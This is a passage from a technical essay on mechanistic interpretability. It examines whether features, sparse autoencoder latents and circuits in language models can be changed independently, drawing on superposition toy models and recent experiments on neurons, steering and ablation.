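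The limited range of doses also matters, because many smooth responses look straight over a short enough range. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found this in a different setting, where language models recover from missing or misspelled words in their input. They moved a model's internal state step by step from its value on the clean text to its value on the damaged text. A straight-line prediction of the output worked well for the first quarter of the distance but was much less accurate over the full distance, especially on inputs where the model failed to recover.

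Many ablations fall outside the safe range. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses equivalent to replacing head 9.6 with its average output. The typical dose was close to 0, but for 40% of the prompt pairs it was below −1 or above 1. For head 9.9, the figure was 8%. Even within the range, a slope measured in the intact network may not hold once something else in the network changes. Predictions of head 11.10's response from its original slope would be wrong by a factor of nearly four when head 10.7 is also under control.

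## How do polysemanticity and superposition stop features from being changed separately?

Each attention head is a separate piece of the network's program, so a researcher who removes one knows exactly what they have removed. Features are harder to isolate because the network may represent a property, such as "this text is in French", with many neurons that also help represent other properties. Changing one of those neurons, or pushing the activations along one feature's direction, can therefore change several features at once.

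A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. The Alignment Forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) accounted for more than half of their neuron's variation.

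Many researchers explain polysemanticity by superposition. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons too, and in some of those cases the features can still be changed separately.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Take two features with values x₁ and x₂, and two neurons that may have negative activations. Let the first feature have the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the second the direction (−0.6, 0.8), so that the activations are

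h₁ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ and h₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are perpendicular, so a later component can recover each feature exactly. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching entry in the feature's direction and adds the products. This sum, called the feature's readout, is 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ = x₁ for the first feature and −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ = x₂ for the second.

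Suppose only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, so the activations are 0.8 and 0.6. If we set the first neuron to zero, the readout of feature 1 falls to 0.36, and that of feature 2 rises from 0 to 0.48 even though feature 2 is still absent. But if we know the directions, we can subtract (0.8, 0.6) from the activations, which removes feature 1 and leaves the readout of feature 2 unchanged. Here there are as many dimensions as features, and the features are only rotated relative to the neurons.

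Training somewhat favors features that line up with individual neurons, because each neuron applies its fixed activation function only to its own weighted sum of inputs. As the essay points out, this effect is weak when features rarely occur together, and noise in training may outweigh it.

A neuron can also look polysemantic because the researcher has the wrong features in mind. To multiply two numbers, a network can use the identity

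xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

A neuron that helps compute the first term responds to a single quantity, x + y, so it fires when x is large and also when y is large. Someone who varied x and y one at a time might list these as two unrelated triggers. A reader commenting on the essay compares this to someone who hasn't studied thermodynamics finding a direction that tracks entropy. The direction would appear to have two meanings because it responds both to heat and to two gases mixing.

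The essay does not demonstrate such cases in a real language model, and it acknowledges that superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of polysemantic neurons.

### Three features in two dimensions

The standard account of superposition comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features through too few dimensions and then restore it. The network computes

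h = Wx, then y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where x holds the n feature values, h has only m dimensions, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to bring y as close to x as possible. Each column of W is one feature's direction.

Call these directions w₁, w₂ and so on, and suppose each has length 1. The activation vector is then

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ.

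To read out feature j, the network takes the dot product of h with wⱼ. Since wⱼ·wⱼ = 1, this gives

rⱼ = xⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} xᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ).

The sum on the right is the interference. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but m dimensions can hold only m perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap.

Let three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −1/2, so r₁ = x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2, and likewise for the others. With b = 0, the network gives these results:

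| Features present, each at 1 | Readouts of features 1, 2, 3 | Outputs after the ReLU | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The network makes no error as long as only one feature is present. Whether that is good enough depends on how often features coincide. If each occurs independently with probability p, the average squared error is

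3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

The network could instead give two features perpendicular directions and ignore the third, for an average error of p. If features occur 1% of the time, this gives an error of 0.01, while representing all three gives an error of about 0.00015. If they occur half the time, representing all three is slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.5. Superposition therefore reduces error when features are sparse, meaning usually absent, and most properties of text are absent from most texts.

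The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network with more dimensions can fit in many more features with much smaller overlaps. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same toy model, describes a partial phase in which the represented features overlap and the network still leaves others out.

Elhage and colleagues found both polysemantic neurons and neurons with a single meaning in one of their models, as researchers do in real networks. They expect superposition to carry over to real networks but are much less sure that its exact geometry will. A language model may therefore have no features at 120-degree angles, even if many of its features overlap.

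### Changing one feature out of three

Suppose features 1 and 2 both have a value of 1, so each has a readout of 0.5. If we remove feature 1 by subtracting w₁ from the activations, the readout of feature 2 rises from 0.5 to 1. The value of feature 2 is still 1, but any later component that relies on this readout will respond as if it had doubled.

In a real network, researchers seldom know how much of a feature to subtract. They often project out its direction instead, which means removing whatever part of the activation vector lies along it:

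h′ = h − (h·w₁)w₁.

When only feature 2 is present, interference gives feature 1 a readout of −0.5 even though feature 1 is absent. Setting that readout to zero amounts to inserting feature 1 at half strength, which lowers the readout of feature 2 from 1 to 0.75.

A cleverer intervention on the activations won't help. The three directions add up to zero, so the readouts do as well:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)·h = 0.

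Any change to h that raises one readout by 1 lowers the other two by a total of 1. More generally, if there are more directions than dimensions, at least one weighted sum of the readouts is always zero, so we can't change the readout of any feature with a non-zero weight in that sum without changing another. Unlike rotated features, these features share something that we can't adjust for only one of them, as in Cartwright's carburettor, where the shape of one chamber set several flows.

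### Relations that hold until someone intervenes

A researcher who watched the toy network on ordinary inputs might not notice the overlap. If features are so rare that only one is ever present at a time, the output for feature 2 always equals feature 2 exactly, because the ReLU removes the interference from the output by setting the negative readouts of absent features to zero.

Now put feature 1, at strength s, into a run where feature 2 is present at 1. The readouts become

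r₁ = s − 0.5 and r₂ = 1 − s/2.

At s = 0.5, the output for feature 2 has fallen to 0.75, but the output for feature 1 is still zero because feature 1 must first cancel the negative value in its own readout. At s = 2, the output for feature 1 is 1.5 and the output for feature 2 is zero.

"The output for feature 2 equals feature 2" is a persistent relation, but it has little autonomy because it holds only while the other features stay at zero. Haavelmo's relation between a car's throttle and its speed is similar. The longer equation, r₂ = x₂ − x₁/2 − x₃/2, is exact before and after the intervention. The network's arithmetic hasn't changed, so the mistake was to describe the readout as belonging to one feature.

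A ReLU alone removes only negative interference. If two feature directions overlap by +0.2, feature 1 at strength 1 gives feature 2 a readout of 0.2 even when feature 2 is absent. The network could cancel this by adding a constant of −0.2, but it would then underestimate feature 2 when it is present. A component that set readouts below 0.3 to zero and left larger ones unchanged would avoid both errors. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that real networks learn to filter out small interference in a similar way, whereas the original toy model penalises all positive interference.

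With a threshold of this kind, the relation holds only over a limited range. Inserting feature 1 at strength 1 leaves the output for feature 2 at zero, but at strength 2 the interference is 0.4, which is enough to make feature 2 appear in the output. Researchers who steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations often use strengths well above normal, so they could leave the range in which the features seemed independent.

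The risk that changing one feature will also change others depends on how much the features overlap, as well as on how many there are. In the toy model, the matrix WᵀW contains all the overlaps, and its entry for features i and j is wᵢ·wⱼ. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how the off-diagonal entries, which represent interference, grow from small at low compression to substantial at high compression.

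### How much do overlaps distort an intervention?

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf derive a limit on the damage in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026). They imagine adding an amount δ to one feature and compare two sets of output probabilities: those the model produces, and those it would produce if the change affected only that feature. Averaged over all d features, the expected squared difference is at most

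½‖A‖² × [E‖(G − I)Z‖² + δ²(d − 1)μ].

Z is the list of feature values, G is the matrix of overlaps (WᵀW in the toy model), I is what G would be if all the features were perpendicular, and μ is the average squared overlap between two features. So the first term in the brackets measures the interference present before the intervention, and the second measures what the intervention adds. The factor ‖A‖ reflects how strongly the features can affect the output.

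For the three features at 120 degrees, each squared overlap is 1/4, so (d − 1)μ is 1/2. No other arrangement of three directions in two dimensions does better. A standard result on such arrangements, the Welch bound, implies that in m dimensions

(d − 1)μ ≥ d/m − 1.

With 20,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the right-hand side is 19. Each overlap could then be as small as about 0.03, so an intervention on one feature would slightly disturb many others. Later components might filter out most of these disturbances, but the theorem doesn't account for that because it assumes that the model reads its features linearly, without a threshold. The theorem also only sets an upper limit on the distortion based on the overlaps, so large overlaps don't guarantee a large distortion.

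Miller and colleagues tested whether smaller overlaps help in practice, using Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 26 layers. After layer 13 they inserted a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites the activations as sums of a few directions, in this case 20 at a time from a dictionary of 65,536. They trained four versions, one with no penalty on overlap and the others with different penalties, and then adjusted the language model to work with each version. The four resulting models solved school mathematics problems about equally well.

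They then found 12 directions that stood for men's first names. In 30 problems about men, they switched off the direction for the name in the text and inserted one for another name, testing 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in the model's solution about 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strictest one. Accuracy was similar across the versions.

In one case, replacing "Mike" with a direction that responds to text about aquariums led the model to write about Aquaman instead. It still correctly worked out how many pages of letters he would write in a year.

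The improvement in the names is clear, but the rest of the evidence for isolation is weaker. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a solver's name has no bearing on the arithmetic, so a correct answer doesn't show much about whether the swap disturbed features that matter to the answer. They also measured how much of the original solution remained, in the same order, after the swap. The share was 0.763 without a penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 with the two milder penalties, and 0.773 with the strictest. A comparison of the dictionary directions used before and after the swap showed a similar pattern. If reducing overlap steadily reduced side effects, the milder penalties should have done better than no penalty, but they did worse on both measures.

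### Neurons with one main job

Some researchers now doubt that superposition makes single neurons as hard to interpret as the field had believed. Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire, who worked on the earlier attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons, published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" in October 2026. He now attributes much of the apparent mixing to poor tools and to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires new triggers related to its old ones.

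IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* recounts Cammarata's best-known example, a neuron in an early vision model that fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, since it also fires for foxes and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. He also describes a neuron in a language model that responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself".

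In his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, he counts the two ends of a neuron's range as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The first attempt had explained 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. He now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in that model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

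Zvi Mowshowitz cautions in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models, and having one main meaning is a looser criterion than having a short explanation that accounts for over half of a neuron's variation. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The essay's accompanying technical paper had not yet come out when IBTimes UK reported on the dispute.

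There is independent evidence that single neurons can be useful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of a language model's preference for a verb that agrees with its subject. They also studied one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that seemed to make the model name a state capital. They scaled its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of the 50 questions, at least one of these factors made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

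The result shows that this neuron has a fairly consistent role across similar questions. Whether that role can be changed separately also depends on what the same change does in other contexts. For each question, Arora and colleagues recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. We can't tell from these probabilities whether the neuron also helps with, say, sentences about a company's capital.

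### What clean neurons would mean for autonomy

If every neuron in a layer represented exactly one feature, a researcher could change each feature separately there, because setting one neuron doesn't alter its neighbours. This would make the features easier to change separately than ones that don't line up with individual neurons. Cammarata's claim is more modest, since a neuron with one main function often has minor, related ones too. Ablating the "diy" neuron to make a model forget the abbreviation might also weaken its handling of "iy".

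Even neurons that each have a single clear meaning could interfere with each other in later components. An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, but they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Their output directions can't all be perpendicular, so the zero-sum argument from the toy example applies to linear readouts from the stream. A later component that detects one neuron's effect may also pick up part of another's. Whether this interference matters depends on how many of these neurons are active together and whether the later component is robust to small disturbances, and we can't determine either by counting the neurons that have a clear meaning.

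An intervention on a polysemantic neuron can sometimes affect only one of its features. Suppose a neuron responds to poetry and to dice. On a page of poetry with no dice, ablating the neuron can disturb only the first of these two features. Ablating it on a poem about gambling might disturb both. An edit to the neuron's weights would apply to every text, so it could affect both features even if they never occurred together.

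A neuron's meaning also doesn't determine how much it contributes. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together. One group of six, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. To study how the six work together, the researchers ablated all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except a few that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all texts. They then removed members of the group. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's predictions don't change and grows as they move away from the original ones.

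| Members of the group removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| The strongest and two others | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Keeping only the strongest of the six neurons restores most of the behaviour, with a divergence of 0.68. Yet removing only that neuron makes almost no difference, because the other five compensate. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, and it resembles the backup heads in GPT-2. This redundancy makes the claim "this neuron produces the vowel after *an*" a poor guide to the effect of removing the neuron. The corresponding claim about all six together is a much better guide. In other groups, the neurons contribute less evenly. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

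Such groups cover a limited part of what the model does. On 10.3% of new texts, at least one group of up to 128 neurons was both necessary and sufficient for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. The search may have missed other groups. Shilov and colleagues speculate that the model reserves a few neurons for common tasks that need precise answers because this reduces interference, but they didn't test this. Each run of their search assigns a neuron to only one group, although they note that the same neuron may take part in several mechanisms.

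## Do sparse autoencoder features act independently?

To change a feature that doesn't line up with any single neuron, a researcher first has to find its direction. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary of directions from the model's activations. Researchers often treat the dictionary as a list of the network's parts and steer a model by turning one entry up or down.

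### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write them as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where x is the activation vector and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The list f has one number for each entry in the dictionary, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The entries are called latents, a name that distinguishes them from the features they are supposed to capture. Each latent j has a direction dⱼ, which is a column of W_dec, so

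x = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e.

The last term, e, is the reconstruction error. Training changes the SAE's weights, while the language model stays as it is, to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty for active latents)

as small as possible over many texts. A larger λ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction.

Penalizing the sum of the activations is common, but it also makes them too small. Suppose one latent has to reproduce a component of size 2, and the penalty's weight λ is 0.4. The loss (2 − f)² + 0.4f is smallest at f = 1.8, so the reconstruction falls short by 0.2. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, refitted the activations of such an SAE without the penalty, and they rose by 22.5% on average. A TopK SAE avoids this problem because it keeps only the k largest activations and doesn't penalize their size.

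Larger dictionaries reduce the error but don't remove it. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small. The largest dictionary, 128 times the size of the smallest, still had 42% of the smallest one's squared error. The remaining error e can affect the model's behaviour, because the SAE's loss counts all parts of x equally, regardless of how later layers use them, and experiments that change latents one by one leave e unchanged.

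### What an autonomous latent would have to do

We can change fⱼ without altering the other terms of the sum, but the later layers of the network receive only the total. To see how the change affects the other latents, we can pass the new total through the encoder again. If we add an amount δ of direction dⱼ, the input to another latent k changes by δ(wₖ·dⱼ), where wₖ is the row of encoder weights for k. This is interference again, and a threshold may or may not filter it out. In a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents, strengthening one latent can also push another out of that set.

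An autonomous latent would therefore have to meet two conditions. First, if we set its value and encode the resulting activation, the other latents should be unchanged. Second, its effect on the output should follow the same relation across contexts, although the effect itself may vary.

The decoder's linearity guarantees neither condition, and it doesn't guarantee additivity, the stronger demand that joint effects equal the sum of separate ones. Let a and b be the contributions of two latents to the input of a later neuron, whose output is

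y = max(0, a + b − 1).

When a and b are both 1, y is 1. Removing either latent, or both, lowers y to 0. The joint effect is therefore half the sum of the separate effects, even though the equation for y holds in every case.

### Adding up the effects of single latents

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far the effects of real latents depart from additivity. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and removed 384 random subsets of them, keeping the rest of the activation vector fixed, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error. After each removal, they recorded a measure of behaviour, such as the margin between the right name and the wrong one. They then used 256 of the subsets to fit a model in which each latent has one fixed effect, and tested the model on the other 128.

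Their main statistic is the share of the variation in behaviour that the additive model leaves unexplained. In the neuron example, the four possible outcomes are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a variance of 3/16. The best additive model predicts 3/4 when both latents are present, 1/4 when one is, and −1/4 when neither is. Its mean squared error is 1/16, which is a third of the variance, so a third of the variation is unexplained.

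Real latents did much better than that. Across three language models and six behaviours, with 1,000 prompts for each combination, the median unexplained share ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%. Ma and colleagues also tried random rotations, which mix the 16 contributions but preserve their total. The SAE's latents were closer to additive than the rotated versions in all 18 combinations. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was 2% for the latents and 12% for the rotations, but the two shares were almost equal for comparing numbers in the same model.

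The main tests used fairly late layers, where effects are more likely to be additive because less computation follows. On factual prompts in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was 27% at layer 8 and 6% at layer 24. It usually fell with depth for the rotated coordinates too, so the low figures in late layers can't be due entirely to the SAE.

Steering was much less predictable. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Allowing each pair of directions an extra joint effect reduced this to 39%. This experiment differed from the earlier tests in at least three ways. The experimenters added vectors that the model had not produced itself, a direction at one layer could change the conditions for a later one, and each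 answer counted only as right or wrong. We can't tell from this experiment how much each difference contributed to the lower predictability.

These are tests of additivity, so the 64% doesn't show that any latent lacks autonomy. The low figures are more informative, because if an additive model fits a prompt well, each latent has nearly the same effect whichever of the other 15 remain. Its effect is then stable under one class of interventions. But the effects are fitted to a single prompt and may differ on another.

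### The same latent in different contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compared a latent's effects across prompts. They used Gemma-2-2B and three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each. They removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the logits of all possible next tokens changed. If the latent always did the same thing, the vectors of logit changes would point in the same direction, though they might differ in size.

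The study used two groups of latents. One group was active throughout tasks in which the prompt contains the answer, such as seeing a random sequence for a second time and repeating the word that followed it the first time. The other group came from a method for changing which country the model assigns to a city.

| Latents | Tested | Classified | One consistent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered from the prompt | 239 | 80 | 3 |
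| Countries of cities | 10,632 | 4,672 | 25 |

The first row counts a latent once for each task that selected it. A latent is "classified" if its effects fitted one of the patterns Hoang and colleagues defined, which include a category for widely scattered effects. They warn against drawing conclusions about the unclassified latents. Even among the classified latents, few had effects in a single direction.

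The latents from the first group clearly affect the model's answers. When Hoang and colleagues removed all nine latents that one SAE had for a word-labelling task, accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly fell from 100% to 18%. When they instead removed nine randomly chosen latents that were about as active, accuracy was still 94% on average.

This experiment comes closer to testing autonomy than the last one, since it tests whether a latent's effect stays the same when the context changes. It doesn't test additivity, because it removes one latent at a time. But its standard is a constant output direction, which autonomy doesn't require. If a latent helps the model copy, removing it should lower the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. These effects have different directions, but both fit the relation "this latent raises the logit of the word to be copied". A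 test of that relation would measure the logit of the correct word in each prompt.

This explanation is weaker for a latent about France, since one would expect France to be affected each time. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the prompt's phrasing. Without the latent, one prompt may lead the model towards Japan and another towards the Spanish language. About a fifth of the country latents did have effects with a simpler pattern, but describing it usually takes several output directions, so steering with one fixed direction would miss part of it.

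### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, so it is hard to tell whether a latent matches one. Bal avoided this problem by using a small artificial network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The network represents 22 of the features and drops the rest.

Researchers often score SAEs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Bal counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a similarity of at least 0.90 to some latent's direction, ignoring the sign. A good SAE recovered all 22 features. Bal then presented each feature alone, removed the matching latent, and compared the change in that feature's output with the average change in the other features' outputs. The intended feature's output typically changed 134 times as much.

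For two of the 22, however, removing the latent had no effect because it never fired when the feature was present, even though both had a similarity above 0.999. This happened because the network had stored some features in pairs with opposite directions, such as features 1 and 8. The SAE learned one latent for both, and because activations can't be negative, the latent fires only for feature 1.

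Yet when Bal forced this latent to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the others did on average. So a latent that is useless for detecting feature 8 can still steer it, though the SAE's encoder could never produce that negative value. The latent also can't adjust one of the two features independently, because pushing towards either one pushes away from the other.

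Bal's abstract reports a much higher failure rate for a deliberately poor SAE, up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 bar. But that figure is 17 of all 22 matches, most of which did not pass. In a second, more tightly controlled run, 3 of the 18 features that passed had a latent that never fired. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, with a lower bar of 0.5. Only seven passed, too few to estimate a failure rate, and one of these had a latent that never fired. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

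The test in the artificial network bears on the first condition for autonomy, that one can set a latent without disturbing other features. Most latents in the good SAE passed. But Bal presented features one at a time, so the test covers only one very simple context. It can't detect interactions between features and therefore can't be used to assess additivity.

### Predicting an intervention from observation

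Researchers usually choose which latents to change by scoring how strongly each one's activation correlates with a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether these scores predict the effect of changing a latent.

In a small example of theirs, two activations always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first activation gives a slope of 1, but changing that activation has no effect on the output. The regression fails in the same way as the price relation in the apple market.

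Guo and colleagues studied four pairs of a language model and an SAE on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language. They predicted the effect of removing each latent in two ways. The first used the slope from regressing the answer's log-probability on the latent's activation at the last token. The second used the gradient, which measures how the model's output on a given prompt responds to a tiny change in each activation.

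When removing a latent had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the regression did so in 17% to 35%. The regression can score below the 50% expected from random guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. It predicts zero for any latent that never fires at the last token, even if the latent fires earlier in the prompt and matters there. For typical latents, the effect per unit given by the gradient was only 3% to 5% of the regression slope.

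They also prove that more careful statistics on the same observations won't necessarily help. Activations on ordinary prompts vary only in certain directions, so two models can predict the same output on every observed prompt but different outputs after an intervention that moves the activations in another direction. Similarly, many planes pass through the line that Frisch's data lay on. The problem is extreme in their own data because they compared at most eleven similar prompts at a time, so the activations varied in at most ten directions out of many thousands. A larger sample would cover more directions, but the regression would still be liable to attribute one latent's effect to another.

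The fitted relation between activation and behaviour is not autonomous here, but the latent may still have a stable effect that the regression gets wrong. The gradient's success doesn't establish such an effect, because Guo and colleagues recomputed the gradient for each prompt. The gradient is also a local measure. For most latents, raising the activation to five times its largest observed value produced a response that differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half. These interventions don't test additivity, because they changed one latent at a time.

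### Splitting and absorption

The experiments so far use a fixed dictionary, but researchers choose its size, and different sizes yield different latents. Leask and colleagues cite an early example of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE has several latents in place of one. The smaller SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and the larger SAE had three, for letters, for digits and for encoded text.

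In absorption, a general latent doesn't fire in some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent represents them instead. Suppose the model represents "begins with L" by the direction l and everything else about the word "London" by the direction m, so its activation on that word is l + m. An SAE could reconstruct this with two latents, one for each direction. But it is sparser if the latent for London has the direction l + m and the latent for L doesn't fire on this word. The reconstruction is just as accurate because London always begins with L.

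The label "begins with L" would then mislead anyone who relied on it. Ablating that latent on "London" does nothing, although the model still represents the first letter, and ablating the London latent removes both the letter and the city. These latents therefore can't be used to adjust the first letter and the city separately, even if the two can be adjusted separately in the model. Both phenomena occur in SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, so using a bigger dictionary doesn't reliably fix the problem.

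### Can a mechanism depend on the size of the dictionary?

Leask and colleagues systematically compared dictionaries of different sizes. In one GPT-2 SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in an SAE half the size. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they captured information it had missed. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE had a larger error on texts where this latent was active than on other texts, and the difference was about twice as large as in the larger SAE.

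Other latents in the larger dictionaries combined several from the smaller ones. To separate these combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people and Germany. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown is partial.

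Sparsity encourages latents that combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can represent any coloured shape with two active latents, one for the colour and one for the shape. A dictionary of nine, with a latent for each combination, needs only one active latent. With the six-latent dictionary, we can turn a blue square red by changing only the colour latents. The nine-latent dictionary has no separate latent for blue, so we have to switch off "blue square" and switch on "red square".

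This makes it hard to regard latents as the network's mechanisms. Training a different dictionary does not change the network, so if its representations of colour and shape can change separately, they could already do so before anyone chose nine latents. The six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries also cannot both be the one correct list of the network's parts.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique set of basic units exists. They conclude that SAEs of different sizes offer different levels of detail, and they advise choosing the size that suits the task. Their evidence comes from two fairly small language models.

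A coarse latent and the finer latents it combines can both support interventions, but only if later quantities depend on the finer latents solely through the coarse one. Let u be the activation of a latent for base64 letters and v that of one for base64 digits, and let a coarser latent have activation s = u + v. If a later quantity is y = 2u + 2v, then y = 2s, and raising s by 1 raises y by 2 however we do it, so the coarse relation predicts the effect as well as the fine one. If instead y = 3u + v, raising s by 1 raises y by 3 when we raise only u and by 1 when we raise only v, so changing s has no definite effect on y unless we specify how u and v change.

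A latent that splits in a larger dictionary could thus still follow an autonomous relation if the rest of the network responds to its parts in the same way. Researchers can test this by changing the finer latents one at a time and comparing the effects. This reply doesn't apply to latents that a smaller dictionary lacks entirely. In the smaller GPT-2 dictionary, some of what distinguishes "make sure" is in the error term, so no setting of the dictionary's 768 latents would change that part separately.

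## Are the circuits for different tasks separate mechanisms?

A behaviour such as adding two numbers usually depends on many heads, neurons or latents. Researchers group the ones that matter into a circuit, and they often describe a network as having separate circuits for different tasks, such as addition and finding the right name. They normally support this description by testing whether removing the circuit damages the behaviour (necessity) and whether the circuit still produces the behaviour when they ablate everything else (sufficiency).

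A circuit can be both necessary and sufficient for its task without being separate from the circuits for other tasks. Suppose a network performs task A with the output y_A = s × a and task B with the output y_B = s × b, where s, a and b come from three components that don't depend on one another. Let all three be 1, so both outputs are 1. Setting s and a to 0 lowers y_A to 0, so this pair is necessary for A. Setting b to 0 leaves y_A at 1, so the pair is also sufficient. By the same tests, s and b form the circuit for B. But removing A's circuit also lowers y_B to 0, because both circuits contain s.

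The components a, b and s are autonomous, since each can change without altering the other two. The circuits are not separate, though, because changing s alters both tasks. To find out whether real circuits are like this, a researcher has to remove one task's circuit and measure how well the network still does the others.

### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran this experiment on six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the names task from GPT-2, multiple-choice questions about coloured objects described in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B.

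They found a circuit for each prompt separately, by scoring every component and keeping the top 10%. Patching components one at a time would take too long, so they estimated the effects with two attribution methods. The first, EAP-IG, averages the gradient of the answer's log-probability over several points between the original prompt and an altered one, then multiplies it by the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts. Averaging helps when the gradient at one point is misleading. For example, if the output is min(1, a) and a is 2, the gradient is 0, although lowering a to 0 would lower the output by 1. The average gradient from 0 to 2 is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect, 1. The second method, relevance patching (RelP), replaces the gradient with a signal that divides the credit for the answer among the components of each layer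 in turn.

A task's circuit S consists of the components that appear in at least half of the circuits for individual prompts. If Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i, Li and Subramani measure consistency by

reuse = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|,

where the bars mean the number of components. Suppose three prompts have the circuits {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Then S is {1, 2}, and the reuse is (1 + 1 + 1/2)/3, or 83%.

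For specificity, let Δ(A, B) be the loss of accuracy on task A, in percentage points, after setting the components of task B's circuit to zero. Then

specificity gap for A = Δ(A, A) − average over the other tasks B of Δ(A, B).

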